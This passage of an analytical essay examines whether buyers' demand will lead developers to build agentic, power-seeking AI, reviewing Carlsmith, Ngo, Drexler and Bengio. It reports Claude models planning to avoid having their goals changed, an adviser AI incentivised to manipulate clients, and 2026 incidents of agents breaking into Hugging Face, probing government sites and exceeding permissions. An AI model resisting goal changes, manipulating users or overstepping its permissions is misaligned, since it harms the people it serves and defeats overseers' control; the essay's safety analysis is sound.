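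Much of what people want done can't be learned through repeated attempts. A company can't launch the same product a thousand times to find out which launch works, and a government can't refight a war. Carlsmith lists creating and selling products, running successful experiments, and achieving political and military goals, along with smaller tasks within them, such as gathering information and managing resources.

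Strategic awareness is useful for related reasons. A system that works among people has to understand what is going on, deal with others who have their own plans, and see which routes to its objective are open. If people want AI to pursue business, military or political objectives, they will want it to recognise and use the available levers of power.

The table is a poor comparison here because people don't buy tables for their flammability, so engineers can look for one that doesn't burn. Petrol is a closer comparison, since people buy it because it burns and wouldn't buy it otherwise. Similarly, a firm buying an AI negotiator wants one that understands what leverage is and how to get more of it, and a negotiator without that understanding would be a worse product. This seems to me the best reason to take premise 2 seriously, though buyers who want a system that understands power are not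 asking for one that takes power from them.

Demand for planning would remain even if people used AI only for advice. A system that predicts events may do better if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith is cautious about such claims, because arguments that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor record. Current self-driving cars, for instance, manage without much big-picture understanding of their surroundings. He still concludes that the work people want from AI plausibly contains many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Building AI without this kind of planning would reduce the risk, but it would also make AI much less useful.

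### Available techniques

Even where a task doesn't require planning, a planner may be the cheapest way to automate it. Developers lack large amounts of training data for many, perhaps most, useful tasks, so they may do better to build one system that can learn new tasks from very little data than a separate system for each task. Carlsmith imagines that the best way might be to train planners that broadly understand how the world works, for example by having many agents learn together in a simulated environment, and then adjust them for particular jobs.

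A hospital might buy a system to draw up its staff rota and get a planner that also understands politics, because nobody sells anything simpler at that price. The hospital would gain nothing from the extra understanding.

Carlsmith also observed that training a system on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. This point fits today's language-model agents fairly well, because their developers mostly started from text instead of simulated worlds. People often write about money, war, office politics and switching off computers, and a developer who wants a model to write good business letters can't easily leave those subjects out of its training data.

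### By-products of sophistication

Carlsmith also describes several ways that agentic planning and strategic awareness might appear without anyone aiming for them. Developers might train a system on a task that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, and the system might learn to do it well by making and executing plans internally. The developers might not expect this or be able to tell that it had happened. A system might also infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking data, much as a burglar can tell from a pile of newspapers that a family is away. And separate systems that interact in complicated ways might together behave like an agent that nobody designed.

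Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, which selected only for reproduction but did so hard enough that it eventually produced humans, who plan. This partly revives the older idea that capability leads to goals by itself. The idea now rests on a guess about what training produces instead of a theorem about preferences, and experiments could in principle check that guess.

It is a stretch to say that a developer has an incentive to build a system that plans when the planning is a side effect of building a better text predictor. The developer wants the better predictor and may not know that it has started to plan. By counting this case, Carlsmith brings premise 2 close to the claim that people will build APS systems for one reason or another. That makes the premise easier to defend, but it also makes evidence about what customers want less decisive.

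Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want AI to do. That would also weaken the worry about by-products, because he thinks planning is more likely to emerge unintentionally in heavily optimised systems the more useful it is. It would weaken the worry about techniques less, since a planner can be the cheapest product even when it isn't the best one. A new technique could remove that worry, but developers would have little commercial reason to look for one unless buyers or regulators began to care about the risk.

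## Ngo's case: six traits of agency and what training selects for

Carlsmith thought the existing overall analysis most similar to his report was one that Richard Ngo had published the year before. Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) calls his case for concern the second species argument. He argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and that those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals. He expects these goals to conflict by default with what humans want, so the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

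In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says that of the four steps in his argument, he is least confident in the one about agency, judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He also admits that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too much on analogies with humans. Human history is also an ambiguous guide, because humans took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. They did it through many individuals each making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further.

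A system has reason to seek power only if its goals are large enough to benefit from it, and it is dangerous only if it keeps seeking power when that leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo uses the term "goal-directed agency" only for systems that meet both conditions, which is a much stricter standard than choosing actions for their expected outcomes.

### Why Ngo wanted a new definition

Ngo distinguishes what a system is good at from the goals it has. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, but no insect has the goal of sustaining one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks the phrase also fits image classifiers and probably AlphaStar. An AI could even gain power this way, for example by trading shares brilliantly without understanding how its trades affect society. Ngo asks when a system has a goal of its own, and he finds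 three existing answers inadequate.

Expected utility maximisation fails because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of reviewers' comments and his replies, Ngo contrasts two extremes. One is an agent with no coherent goals, though an observer can still fit a utility function to its behaviour. The other is the chess program Deep Blue, which evaluates its moves with an explicit internal utility function. People who talk about "agents with utility functions" usually have something like Deep Blue in mind, but Ngo doubts that AGIs will have explicit utility functions, since humans don't.

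One reviewer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, thought the difference between real and fitted utility functions was clear enough to be useful. He compared a bitcoin miner, which keeps trying numbers until the result falls below a threshold, with a program that runs the same calculation ten times and stops. The miner is obviously optimising something, while the other program has at most a silly preference for stopping after ten rounds. Shah agreed, but said the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect AGIs to resemble the miner. Another reviewer, Buck Shlegeris, first called Ngo's view of utility functions contentious but later accepted it.

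Dennett's proposal, the intentional stance, is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Ngo objects that this works only if one already knows which goals the system is likely to have. People have a good idea of what other people want, but they lack such knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters. A commenter replied that goals have a special structure, such as being easy to state briefly, so there may be few enough candidates for the method to work.

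Both proposals rely only on behaviour, which Ngo thinks makes it hard to account for systems that pursue a goal badly. A beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win, though someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the beginner wanted to lose. Ngo therefore wants a definition that refers to how the system thinks.

Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had defined a mesa-optimiser as a trained system that itself searches through options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Ngo calls this a promising start but doesn't know what "explicitly represented" means, or whether a human brain explicitly represents anything. The definition also doesn't distinguish a person making plans from gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers slightly to improve its score.

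Another reviewer, Adam Gleave, objected to any definition of this kind. He argued that one could, in principle, replace a mesa-optimiser with a huge table listing its output for every input. The table wouldn't count as a mesa-optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, yet it would behave identically and be just as dangerous. Ngo replied that such extreme cases mislead our intuitions. He added that we can't explain behaviour by looking at behaviour alone, since a system that fails in a new setting may be incompetent or may be competently pursuing something else.

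### The six traits

Ngo's alternative is to list the abilities that a goal-directed system uses:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An advanced physics model might lack this if its picture of the world left out the model itself.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. A question-answering system might lack this if it only ever considered which subproblem to solve next.
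- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. A system that kept to fixed rules whatever the result would lack this, and people lack it in part, since they often refuse to lie even when a lie would help.
- Scale: its choices depend on effects over large distances and long times. A warehouse robot that cared only about the shelf in front of it would lack this.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best. A group of AIs with conflicting goals would lack this, as does a person torn between an impulse and a considered aim.
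- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. An agent that could carry out other AIs' plans but couldn't rethink them would lack this.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo presents the list as a starting point. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is somewhat consequentialist, because it sends drivers around congestion. Ngo told a commenter that a system counts as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the traits. The commenter suspected that the first three together just describe an optimiser, which still needs an objective for scoring its plans. Ngo answered that his definition requires a system to represent the value of its choices, without a separate formula for its objective. He was unsure how much of an improvement this was.

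Coherence on Ngo's list means how well a system's parts work together, an empirical property that can be high or low depending on training. In coherence theorems, the word refers to whether preferences obey certain rules. A group of AIs trained mainly to cooperate may act as one agent even if no member is very agentic, while AIs that learn by competing with each other may pursue conflicting goals, however intelligent they are.

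Much of the argument depends on how closely the six traits are linked. If they always occur together, a customer who pays for planning also gets concern for distant consequences. Otherwise, a firm might buy a superb planner that cares only about this week's deliveries. Yudkowsky holds something close to the first view. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan (2022) he agrees that, in the extreme case, it becomes very hard to stop a highly intelligent system from treating humans as means or enlarging its goals, but he doubts that this holds for systems only somewhat better than humans at work such as research. The first AGIs would probably be systems of the latter kind, so the traits may be separable for at least a while.

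### What training selects for

Commercial demand is only one of Ngo's four grounds for his view of how agency will develop. He starts by arguing that intelligence alone does not produce agency. Intelligence makes the six traits easier to acquire, but a system will develop them only if training selects for them. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing without being goal-directed in its own right. Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can, yet have none of the six traits.

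The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo challenged this with a thought experiment in the *Commentary*. He imagined evolution selecting AIs with bodies purely for predicting what they will observe. The first successful ones would walk into a pitch-black hole, where nothing surprising happens. Under enough selection, their descendants would take over the world and make it simple, so they could go on predicting it forever. Ngo answered that even if a takeover would improve predictions, training would also have to give the system the motives and skills that lead to one, and a system that only reads web pages may never learn to do anything but scroll. It might also learn to want to understand the world, which would give it no reason to make the world simpler.

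Ngo used the example of dogs to make the same point to Filan. In some abstract sense, selective breeding gives dogs an incentive to take over the world, but it hasn't pushed their motives in that direction. The best possible way to earn a reward may have little influence on what training produces.

Ngo next argues that some training environments select for agency. In a complex simulated world, agents that plan far ahead will generally do better. If the world contains rivals, agents also have to change their plans when an opponent interferes. In the *Commentary*, Ngo calls selection for agency almost certain in a competitive virtual world, but says it can be very weak when developers train a system first on language, then on maths and other information-processing tasks. Rewarding a single agent for building interesting things might or might not select for agency. He suspects that making a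 system agentic may be nearly as hard as making it intelligent, in which case slight selection pressure wouldn't be enough. He also warns that competition has unpredictable results, since interaction between humans led to altruism as well as strategy.

If several training methods could produce AGI, Ngo expects economic pressure to push researchers towards those that produce the most agentic systems, because these systems will be the most useful. Suppose one method trains an AI to answer questions about a firm's accounts and another trains it to run a simulated firm. Both may produce an excellent accountant, but the second can also chase late payments and renegotiate a loan. If customers pay more for that, developers will choose the second method, and training will select for planning and flexibility.

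Demand therefore matters only if developers have a choice. Customers who wanted agents might have to do without them if question-answering were the only training method that worked, and customers would get agents whether or not they wanted them if competitive simulation were the only one. Ngo also assumes that alignment problems won't become serious until AGI is close, since customers would pay less for an agent they couldn't trust. He thinks most safety researchers would rather build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align more agentic ones, but buyers don't necessarily share that priority.

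Finally, Ngo argues that a system able to modify itself has reason to become more agentic, because greater agency would help it achieve its goals. This incentive can only strengthen agency that already exists, since a system with no goals has nothing to gain from the change.

### Moravec's paradox and systems that answer questions

Ngo's main evidence against expecting agency is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks humans find hard are often easy for AI, and vice versa. It suggests that scientific research might be easier to automate than goals and desires. To us, understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked because our ancestors survived by doing both. AIs don't share that history, so even a system that learns by trial and error may not develop all six traits if developers train it mainly to answer questions.

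Several reviewers of Ngo's draft were unimpressed by his use of the paradox. Shlegeris thought it depended on which tasks one picks, since writing correct code and proving theorems are hard for both humans and computers. Shah thought it applied mostly to older AI that programmers hand-coded with logical rules. Ngo replied that he would still be surprised if a language model wrote good code and did good maths before anyone had built an agentic AGI.

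Language models went on to do both while they were still unreliable agents, so the paradox has held up better than he expected. But developers soon began building agents around the same models, as we would expect from the economic argument.

Ngo also thinks that question-answering systems may become more agentic. A system with the goal of helping its users understand the world could be much more useful than one that merely answers accurately. For example, suppose a student asks how to solve an equation that is the wrong one for their problem. An accurate answer would solve the equation, but a system trying to help would point out the mistake, which requires some idea of what the student is trying to do.

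### How small goals might become large ones

None of these grounds directly explains the trait of scale. Developers can't give an AI thousands of attempts at a twenty-year career, so training tasks will be smaller and shorter than many of the tasks people care about. Ngo expects large-scale goals to arise through generalisation, in which a system applies what it learned in training to new situations.

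Ngo's main evidence comes from humans. Evolution never selected people for caring about events centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to such events. If evolution shapes someone to become the most important person in their tribe, and they then discover that there are a million tribes, they might still care only about their own tribe, or they might want to be the most important person they know of. Kokotajlo argued in the *Commentary* that both motives would have served their ancestors equally well, but that wanting to be the most important person is simpler and so perhaps more likely.

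Ngo thinks of goals as built from the agent's concepts, so a goal can grow as the agent extends those concepts to new cases. An agent that learns to accumulate resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. One that learns by beating rivals in a game might keep trying to outcompete rivals in the real world. He calls this speculative, and in replies to commenters he is quite uncertain whether ordinary training would produce goals that extend so far beyond their original setting.

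Developers have a commercial reason to encourage some of this. An AI chief executive has to weigh the worldwide consequences of its actions over years or decades, and Ngo expects researchers to aim for both the ability and the motivation to do so. Demand therefore has a second role in his argument, as a reason AIs might develop large-scale goals. The difficulty, he told Filan, is that people want an AI to generalise creatively about almost everything except the size of its own goals. A company may want its AI chief executive to think twenty years ahead about the company without developing ambitions for anything else.

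### The deep learning version

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) restate the argument in terms of modern training methods. They assume that developers train a large network on a great deal of data, then use human feedback to reward good behaviour on a wide range of computer tasks. They replace the six traits with a single definition, under which a system plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours.

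The agent PlaNet illustrates the definition. It has learned separate models of its current situation, of how actions change that situation, and of how much reward each situation brings. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to refine its plan. If the reward model represents outcomes in the world, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. A single network without separate models could learn to do something similar. In a simple car-racing experiment, networks rewarded only for driving also learned to predict the results of their actions.

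Ngo and colleagues take no firm position on how far existing systems have such goals, and argue only that the tendency will grow. They reason that planning makes good use of limited data, and that humans rely on it when their actions have effects much later. Developers will therefore choose networks that can plan, and training will push those networks to develop goals. This argument gives customers a smaller role than Ngo's 2020 report does, and is closer to Carlsmith's point about available techniques. Demand becomes relevant again when developers train systems directly on long tasks, such as running a large organisation.

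The paper also has better evidence on generalisation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". But a system can generalise the wrong goal. In one toy environment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key, and during training there were always more boxes than keys. When researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent competently went on collecting keys it had no use for.

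A 2025 revision adds newer experiments. In one, Claude models planned beyond the end of their current task to avoid having their goals changed. This is some evidence of scale, though a goal that outlasts one conversation is far from a plan for decades. In another, Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as the models become more capable. Proponents of the older argument tried to deduce something like this from theorems, but Mazeika and colleagues measured it, so results from future models could contradict it. The finding is also weak evidence of agency on its own, because a model might rank outcomes consistently when asked and do nothing to bring them about.

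### Ngo and Carlsmith compared

Ngo's definition of agency is more demanding than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's planners can have short-term objectives, and he treats awareness of power as a separate property, whereas Ngo includes self-awareness and scale in agency itself. This makes it easier to show that people will pay for Carlsmith's planners, and harder to show that those planners would seek power. A system with all six of Ngo's traits would be much closer to seeking power, but customers don't need all six for a task like delivering a parcel.

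To explain where agency comes from, Carlsmith starts with the work people want done, though he allows that planning may also emerge as a by-product. Ngo starts with training, which he expects to produce little agency unless the tasks reward acting well over time.

Carlsmith judges whether a system is an agent by asking whether assuming that it plans predicts its behaviour, whereas Ngo asks how it thinks. The two tests may often agree in practice, and both writers have doubts about whether AlphaStar is an agent. Carlsmith's forecast would be undermined if systems that don't plan could do the valuable work just as cheaply, and Ngo's if the training methods that worked best turned out not to reward agency, even if every customer wanted an agent.

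## Whether the demand has to be met by agents

A firm that pays for results may not care how it gets them. If a system that doesn't plan can get a crate to Milan as cheaply and reliably as one that does, demand for delivered crates gives nobody a reason to build planners. Before giving his three reasons to expect APS systems, Carlsmith gives five reasons to doubt that people will want them. He took these five largely from an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel.

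### Carlsmith's reasons for doubt

Many valuable tasks don't seem to need planning. Carlsmith mentions translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond. Perhaps most of the work that gives people power doesn't need planning either. He limits the point to the level of performance AI had reached by 2021, since the best possible translator might work quite differently from a fairly good one.

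Specialisation is another reason to think the demand could be met without agents. Factories do well with workers who each do one job, and a system that only inspects welds needs little broad knowledge of the world. But specialised systems might plan once someone connects them.

Carlsmith also thought that the AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. This was partly because nobody could yet build systems with both, but he suggested it might also indicate which systems would matter most economically. Developers have since begun selling agents, and they did so soon after they could build usable ones, which is evidence that agents will be the systems that matter most.

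The last two reasons concern drawbacks of planners. If planners are dangerous, developers may prefer to build something else. Planning and strategic awareness may also go along with properties that make a system's own welfare matter morally, and some people would then object to building it. Carlsmith expects developers to differ in how much weight they give each drawback, and he thinks many could ignore the moral one. That seems right, because ignoring a system's welfare doesn't hurt a firm unless customers object or the law forbids it, whereas a firm that ignores the danger may itself be harmed in an accident.

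He concludes that if APS systems arrive, they will work alongside many systems of other kinds, some of which may help to control them. He also thinks APS systems may never be very important.

Carlsmith distrusts arguments that infer what an AI will need from how humans do a task. This distrust applies to the whole debate, though it rests on an impression rather than a count of successes and failures. He is also wary of claims that a task obviously requires some ability, even when they are not based on humans. A squirrel burying nuts seems to be planning for the winter, but it may not be. Writing complex code might also have seemed to require high-level planning, yet when GPT-3-like systems began to write code, it was unclear whether they planned at all.

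The same doubt applies to the example of the landslide that closed the Alpine pass. A system trained on records of ten thousand closed roads might rebook the crate by repeating a learned response, without planning. As the training data cover more situations, fewer are new enough to need a plan.

### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed alternative to agents. Drexler argues that AI could come to do practically anything without anyone building a general-purpose agent, because people could combine many AI services. The forum LessWrong defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

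Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program may need a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology, because a translator who understands a text makes fewer mistakes. It might contain more knowledge than any human has. But it only takes in one text and returns another, and if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, they penalise computation used for anything else. Drexler makes the same point about the components of AI development systems, which he says "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

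The generality comes from a service that develops new services. A customer describes a new product and answers questions about it, and development systems suggest designs, build and test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Since these systems can do this for any task, Drexler holds that comprehensive AI services would have all the abilities people expect of an AGI. The products don't need to contain the systems that developed them. For example, manufacturers of self-driving cars already collect driving data from a whole fleet, train the software centrally and send the updated version to every car.

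Designing things might seem to need an agent, since the designer has to model the world, make plans and talk to people. Drexler therefore shows how to divide the work. Take a town that wants a footbridge:

- One component discusses the bridge with the town's officials and turns their remarks and sketches into a rough description.
- Another turns the description into technical specifications, going back to the officials when something is unclear.
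- A third generates possible designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and tries again.
- Other systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds the bridge.

No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler adds that a single agent would have to do the same work internally, so combining the components into one agent doesn't reduce the work and makes the steps harder to inspect.

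This arrangement keeps people involved in decisions, and Branwen thought that would be too slow. Drexler answers that it depends on the decision. Speed matters so much in missile defence and high-frequency trading that people will hand those decisions to machines. Strategic decisions, by contrast, have higher stakes and allow more time. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for very fast responses. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior managers can keep the final choice without falling behind.

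That is plausible for senior managers, but much paid work consists of decisions far smaller than those in missile defence or nuclear strategy, such as rebooking a crate at two in the morning. Paying someone to approve each of them costs money. Drexler could reply that his services include agents with limited tasks, and that one of these could do the rebooking.

Drexler's reply makes his disagreement with Carlsmith smaller than it looks. Drexler denies that buyers have a compelling reason to want an agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, but Carlsmith's APS systems don't have to be agents of that kind. A service that plans a company's entry into the Brazilian market, carries out the plan for six months and then stops could meet both Drexler's definition of a service and Carlsmith's definition of a planner. Demand for many such services would be an incentive to build APS systems.

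Even the narrower claim seems too strong. Although an economy could get all its driving, designing and nursing from services, a person who just wants to be richer may not know which service to ask for. A system that finds its own ways to make money would be worth more to them than a catalogue of services. Drexler calls such agents money-maximizers and says they would cause particularly difficult problems. He also accepts that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, since many people dream of building them and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes the services will come first and help people control the agents.

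A service that only gives advice can still have an incentive to manipulate its client, depending on how developers score it. Suppose a client would gain 100 from plan A and 80 from plan B, but has a 50% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B. If developers score the adviser on what actually happens, its expected score is 50 for recommending A and 72 for recommending B. The adviser does best to recommend B, or to make A sound better than it is. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on what would happen if the client followed it. A then scores 100 whatever the chance of acceptance, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. But he concedes that sellers compete for customers, and the most popular adviser may be the most flattering one.

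### The automated chief executive

Carlsmith uses a toy example to show how a system can plan even if none of its components do. In the example, a company connects four systems to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. The first predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. The second generates plans that the first predicts will lead to high earnings. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

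The generator might propose a price cut worth 20 million euros to the company, a supplier purchase worth 50 million, and a secret price-fixing deal with competitors worth 90 million. The third system predicts that the judges would reject only the price-fixing, so the company buys the supplier. The fourth system assigns the work of valuing the supplier, raising the money and writing to its owners.

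None of the four systems is trying to make the company money by legal means. The forecaster, for example, would predict the effects of a terrible plan as readily as those of a good one. But the combination chooses actions for their effect on earnings, and anyone who assumes that it wants legal profits will predict its choices well. By Carlsmith's standard, it is a planner. It is also strategically aware, because predicting earnings accurately requires understanding what control over a supplier would do for the company. He stresses that somebody deliberately designed the four systems to do a planner's job.

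Carlsmith's planners don't have to maximise utility, so Drexler's argument that a system of AI services is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent doesn't answer the example, though it may be true. The parts of a planner can also disagree, as they do in companies. A company's sales and finance departments may fight over every budget, but the company can still deliberately open a factory in Poland.

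Building the executive from parts lets engineers test each part separately and lets a person take over one of them. If the company's directors, rather than the third system, judged the plans, they would see the price-fixing before it happened. Carlsmith thinks this kind of oversight may be a useful check, but that it makes little difference if the person doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole system. A director with 400 plans to approve in a 40-hour week can spend six minutes on each, and will probably sign whatever looks normal. Carlsmith also expects pressure to remove the director as AI gets faster.

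Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor a process from outside without slowing it down. He makes this argument about basic AI research, whose products needn't affect the world directly. For applications that do affect it directly, he expects extensive human involvement during development, which he sees as part of giving customers what they want.

The example shows that a system can be an agent even if none of its components is. An automated chief executive has to plan, whether one component does the planning or several share it, so a company that wanted to avoid planning systems would have to leave the planning to people. The example doesn't show that the whole system would be dangerous, and being able to inspect the components may make it much safer.

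### An AI that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes leaving action to people. In its design, "Scientist AI", a world model generates theories that explain the available data, and a second component uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train the system to understand events instead of imitating or pleasing people.

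A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. An election forecast might change how people vote and so help cause the result it predicts. To prevent this, users would ask the system to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

Bengio and his colleagues foresee three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers safely build even more intelligent AI. A buyer's costs would differ for each use.

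In science, the system would suggest theories and experiments to test them. If a drug company's main problem is deciding what to try, it could get much of what it wants this way. The company would still need people, or other machines, to order the chemicals and run the tests. A freight company would benefit less, because its delays come mostly from waiting for somebody to act.

As a check on agents, the system would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The limit has to be strict, because small risks add up. If an agent takes 200 actions on a job and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 2%, assuming the risks are independent. A limit of 1 in a million would cut this to 0.02%, but the system would also block more harmless actions because it couldn't be that sure they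 were safe. The buyer would have to pay for a second AI and accept some delay and lost work. This may be the easiest of the three uses to sell, but the buyer would still be using an agent.

Nobody yet knows how much computing power the system would need. Bengio and his colleagues write that calculating the correct probabilities may in general take a very large amount, although a more modest amount would give an approximation. The firm safety guarantees apply only in the limit, as computing power increases.

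Someone could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what to do next to achieve a goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. Software could do all of this in the user's place. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this danger and want technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it. But a successful Scientist AI would still leave the commercial temptation to build agents in place, and perhaps make it easier to give in to.

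They concede that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". Part of their hope is that countries may find it easier to agree on rules against the worst risks if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. So the proposal challenges the premise that developers will build whatever sells best more than it challenges the premise that agents do many tasks best.

There are also intermediate options. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests making agents safer by limiting what they know, what they can do or how far ahead they can plan. An agent that can spend up to 2,000 euros and plan only to the end of the week might be enough for a freight company.

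### What buyers have done so far

The consulting firm McKinsey regularly surveys companies about their use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, its August 2026 report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

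According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Of the respondents, 36% worked for organisations above the billion-dollar mark, so the 40% figure is based on about 620 people. If the other respondents all worked for smaller organisations, about 28% of the whole sample were scaling agents. In the previous survey, which had 1,993 participants, 23% were scaling agents and another 39% were experimenting, according to the Montana Standard. Growth across the whole sample was therefore smaller than the figure for large companies suggests.

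Most organisations that use agents probably don't use them for much. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing. A large company can count towards the 40% even if only one department uses agents.

The effect on profits is even less impressive. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. This may be because savings take time to appear, or because companies are buying agents mainly to keep up with competitors. Either way, the survey is better evidence that companies want to delegate work than that agents do it more cheaply. It also relies on companies' own reports.

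The survey also doesn't show how the software works. The Montana Standard describes agents as software that can plan and execute multi-step work on its own, but a manager answering a questionnaire knows what the product does and usually doesn't know how it works. Some respondents may have counted as agents fixed scripts that call a language model at five set points and carry out several steps without help, but follow a plan written by a programmer.

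METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has better evidence about capability. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days.

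These numbers are imprecise. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so GPT-5's might be nearer 170 minutes. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. The horizons are also measured at a 50% success rate, which is far below what most buyers would accept.

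Still, the trend makes it hard to argue that agents will remain too incompetent to be worth buying. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the horizon measures how long the work takes a human, not how far ahead the AI plans. A person would need five hours to make the same one-minute correction in 300 files, but an AI could do it one file at a time without planning beyond the current one.

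Whether this matters depends on the definition of agency. A system that reliably finishes long and varied tasks would probably meet Carlsmith's definition. Sales figures can't show whether it meets Ngo's, so researchers would also have to put it in situations where habit and planning would lead to different behaviour.

### Danger as a cost

The risk that agents might cause a catastrophe is a reason not to buy them. In 2019, Shah replied to a commenter who had defended the advantages of goal-directed systems that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient, so alternatives don't have to perform as well to compete with it. He admitted that people might build such a system anyway because they underestimated the risk or were racing each other, but he hoped to convince the relevant developers of the danger.

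The weakness of this reply is that the developer doesn't bear the whole cost. Suppose an agent would earn its developer 8 billion dollars more than a safer product, but has a 1% chance of causing 1 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion, which is more than the gain. But a company worth 500 billion can't lose more than 500 billion, so its own expected loss is only 5 billion and its expected net gain is 3 billion. If its managers believe the chance is 0.1%, they will expect to lose only half a billion.

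Developers may well believe that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that their financial interests, and their wish to think well of themselves, can blind them to the risks. A developer that holds back also removes only part of the danger if a rival releases a similar agent anyway.

In 2026 the danger led two AI companies to pause training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

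OpenAI went further in September. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A language model needs tools to do anything beyond producing text, so the company was restricting what makes an agent useful. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

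Shah's reply looks better after these events than it did in 2019. A leading company gave up training time and postponed a major product because of how its agents behaved. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so the company's safety and commercial interests partly coincided in this case.

But OpenAI did not switch to tools. On 3 September, between the two pauses, it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld model. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Its competitors also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of users. *Business Today* headlined its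 report "Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks".

So far, danger has delayed particular agents and made developers spend more on safeguards, but it has not shifted demand to another kind of AI. A few months are not much evidence, and a worse accident or a strict law might still shift it. The pauses also followed visible misbehaviour. An agent that behaved well in every test and sought power only later would not give its developer that reason to pause.

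## Whether the agents that customers want would seek power

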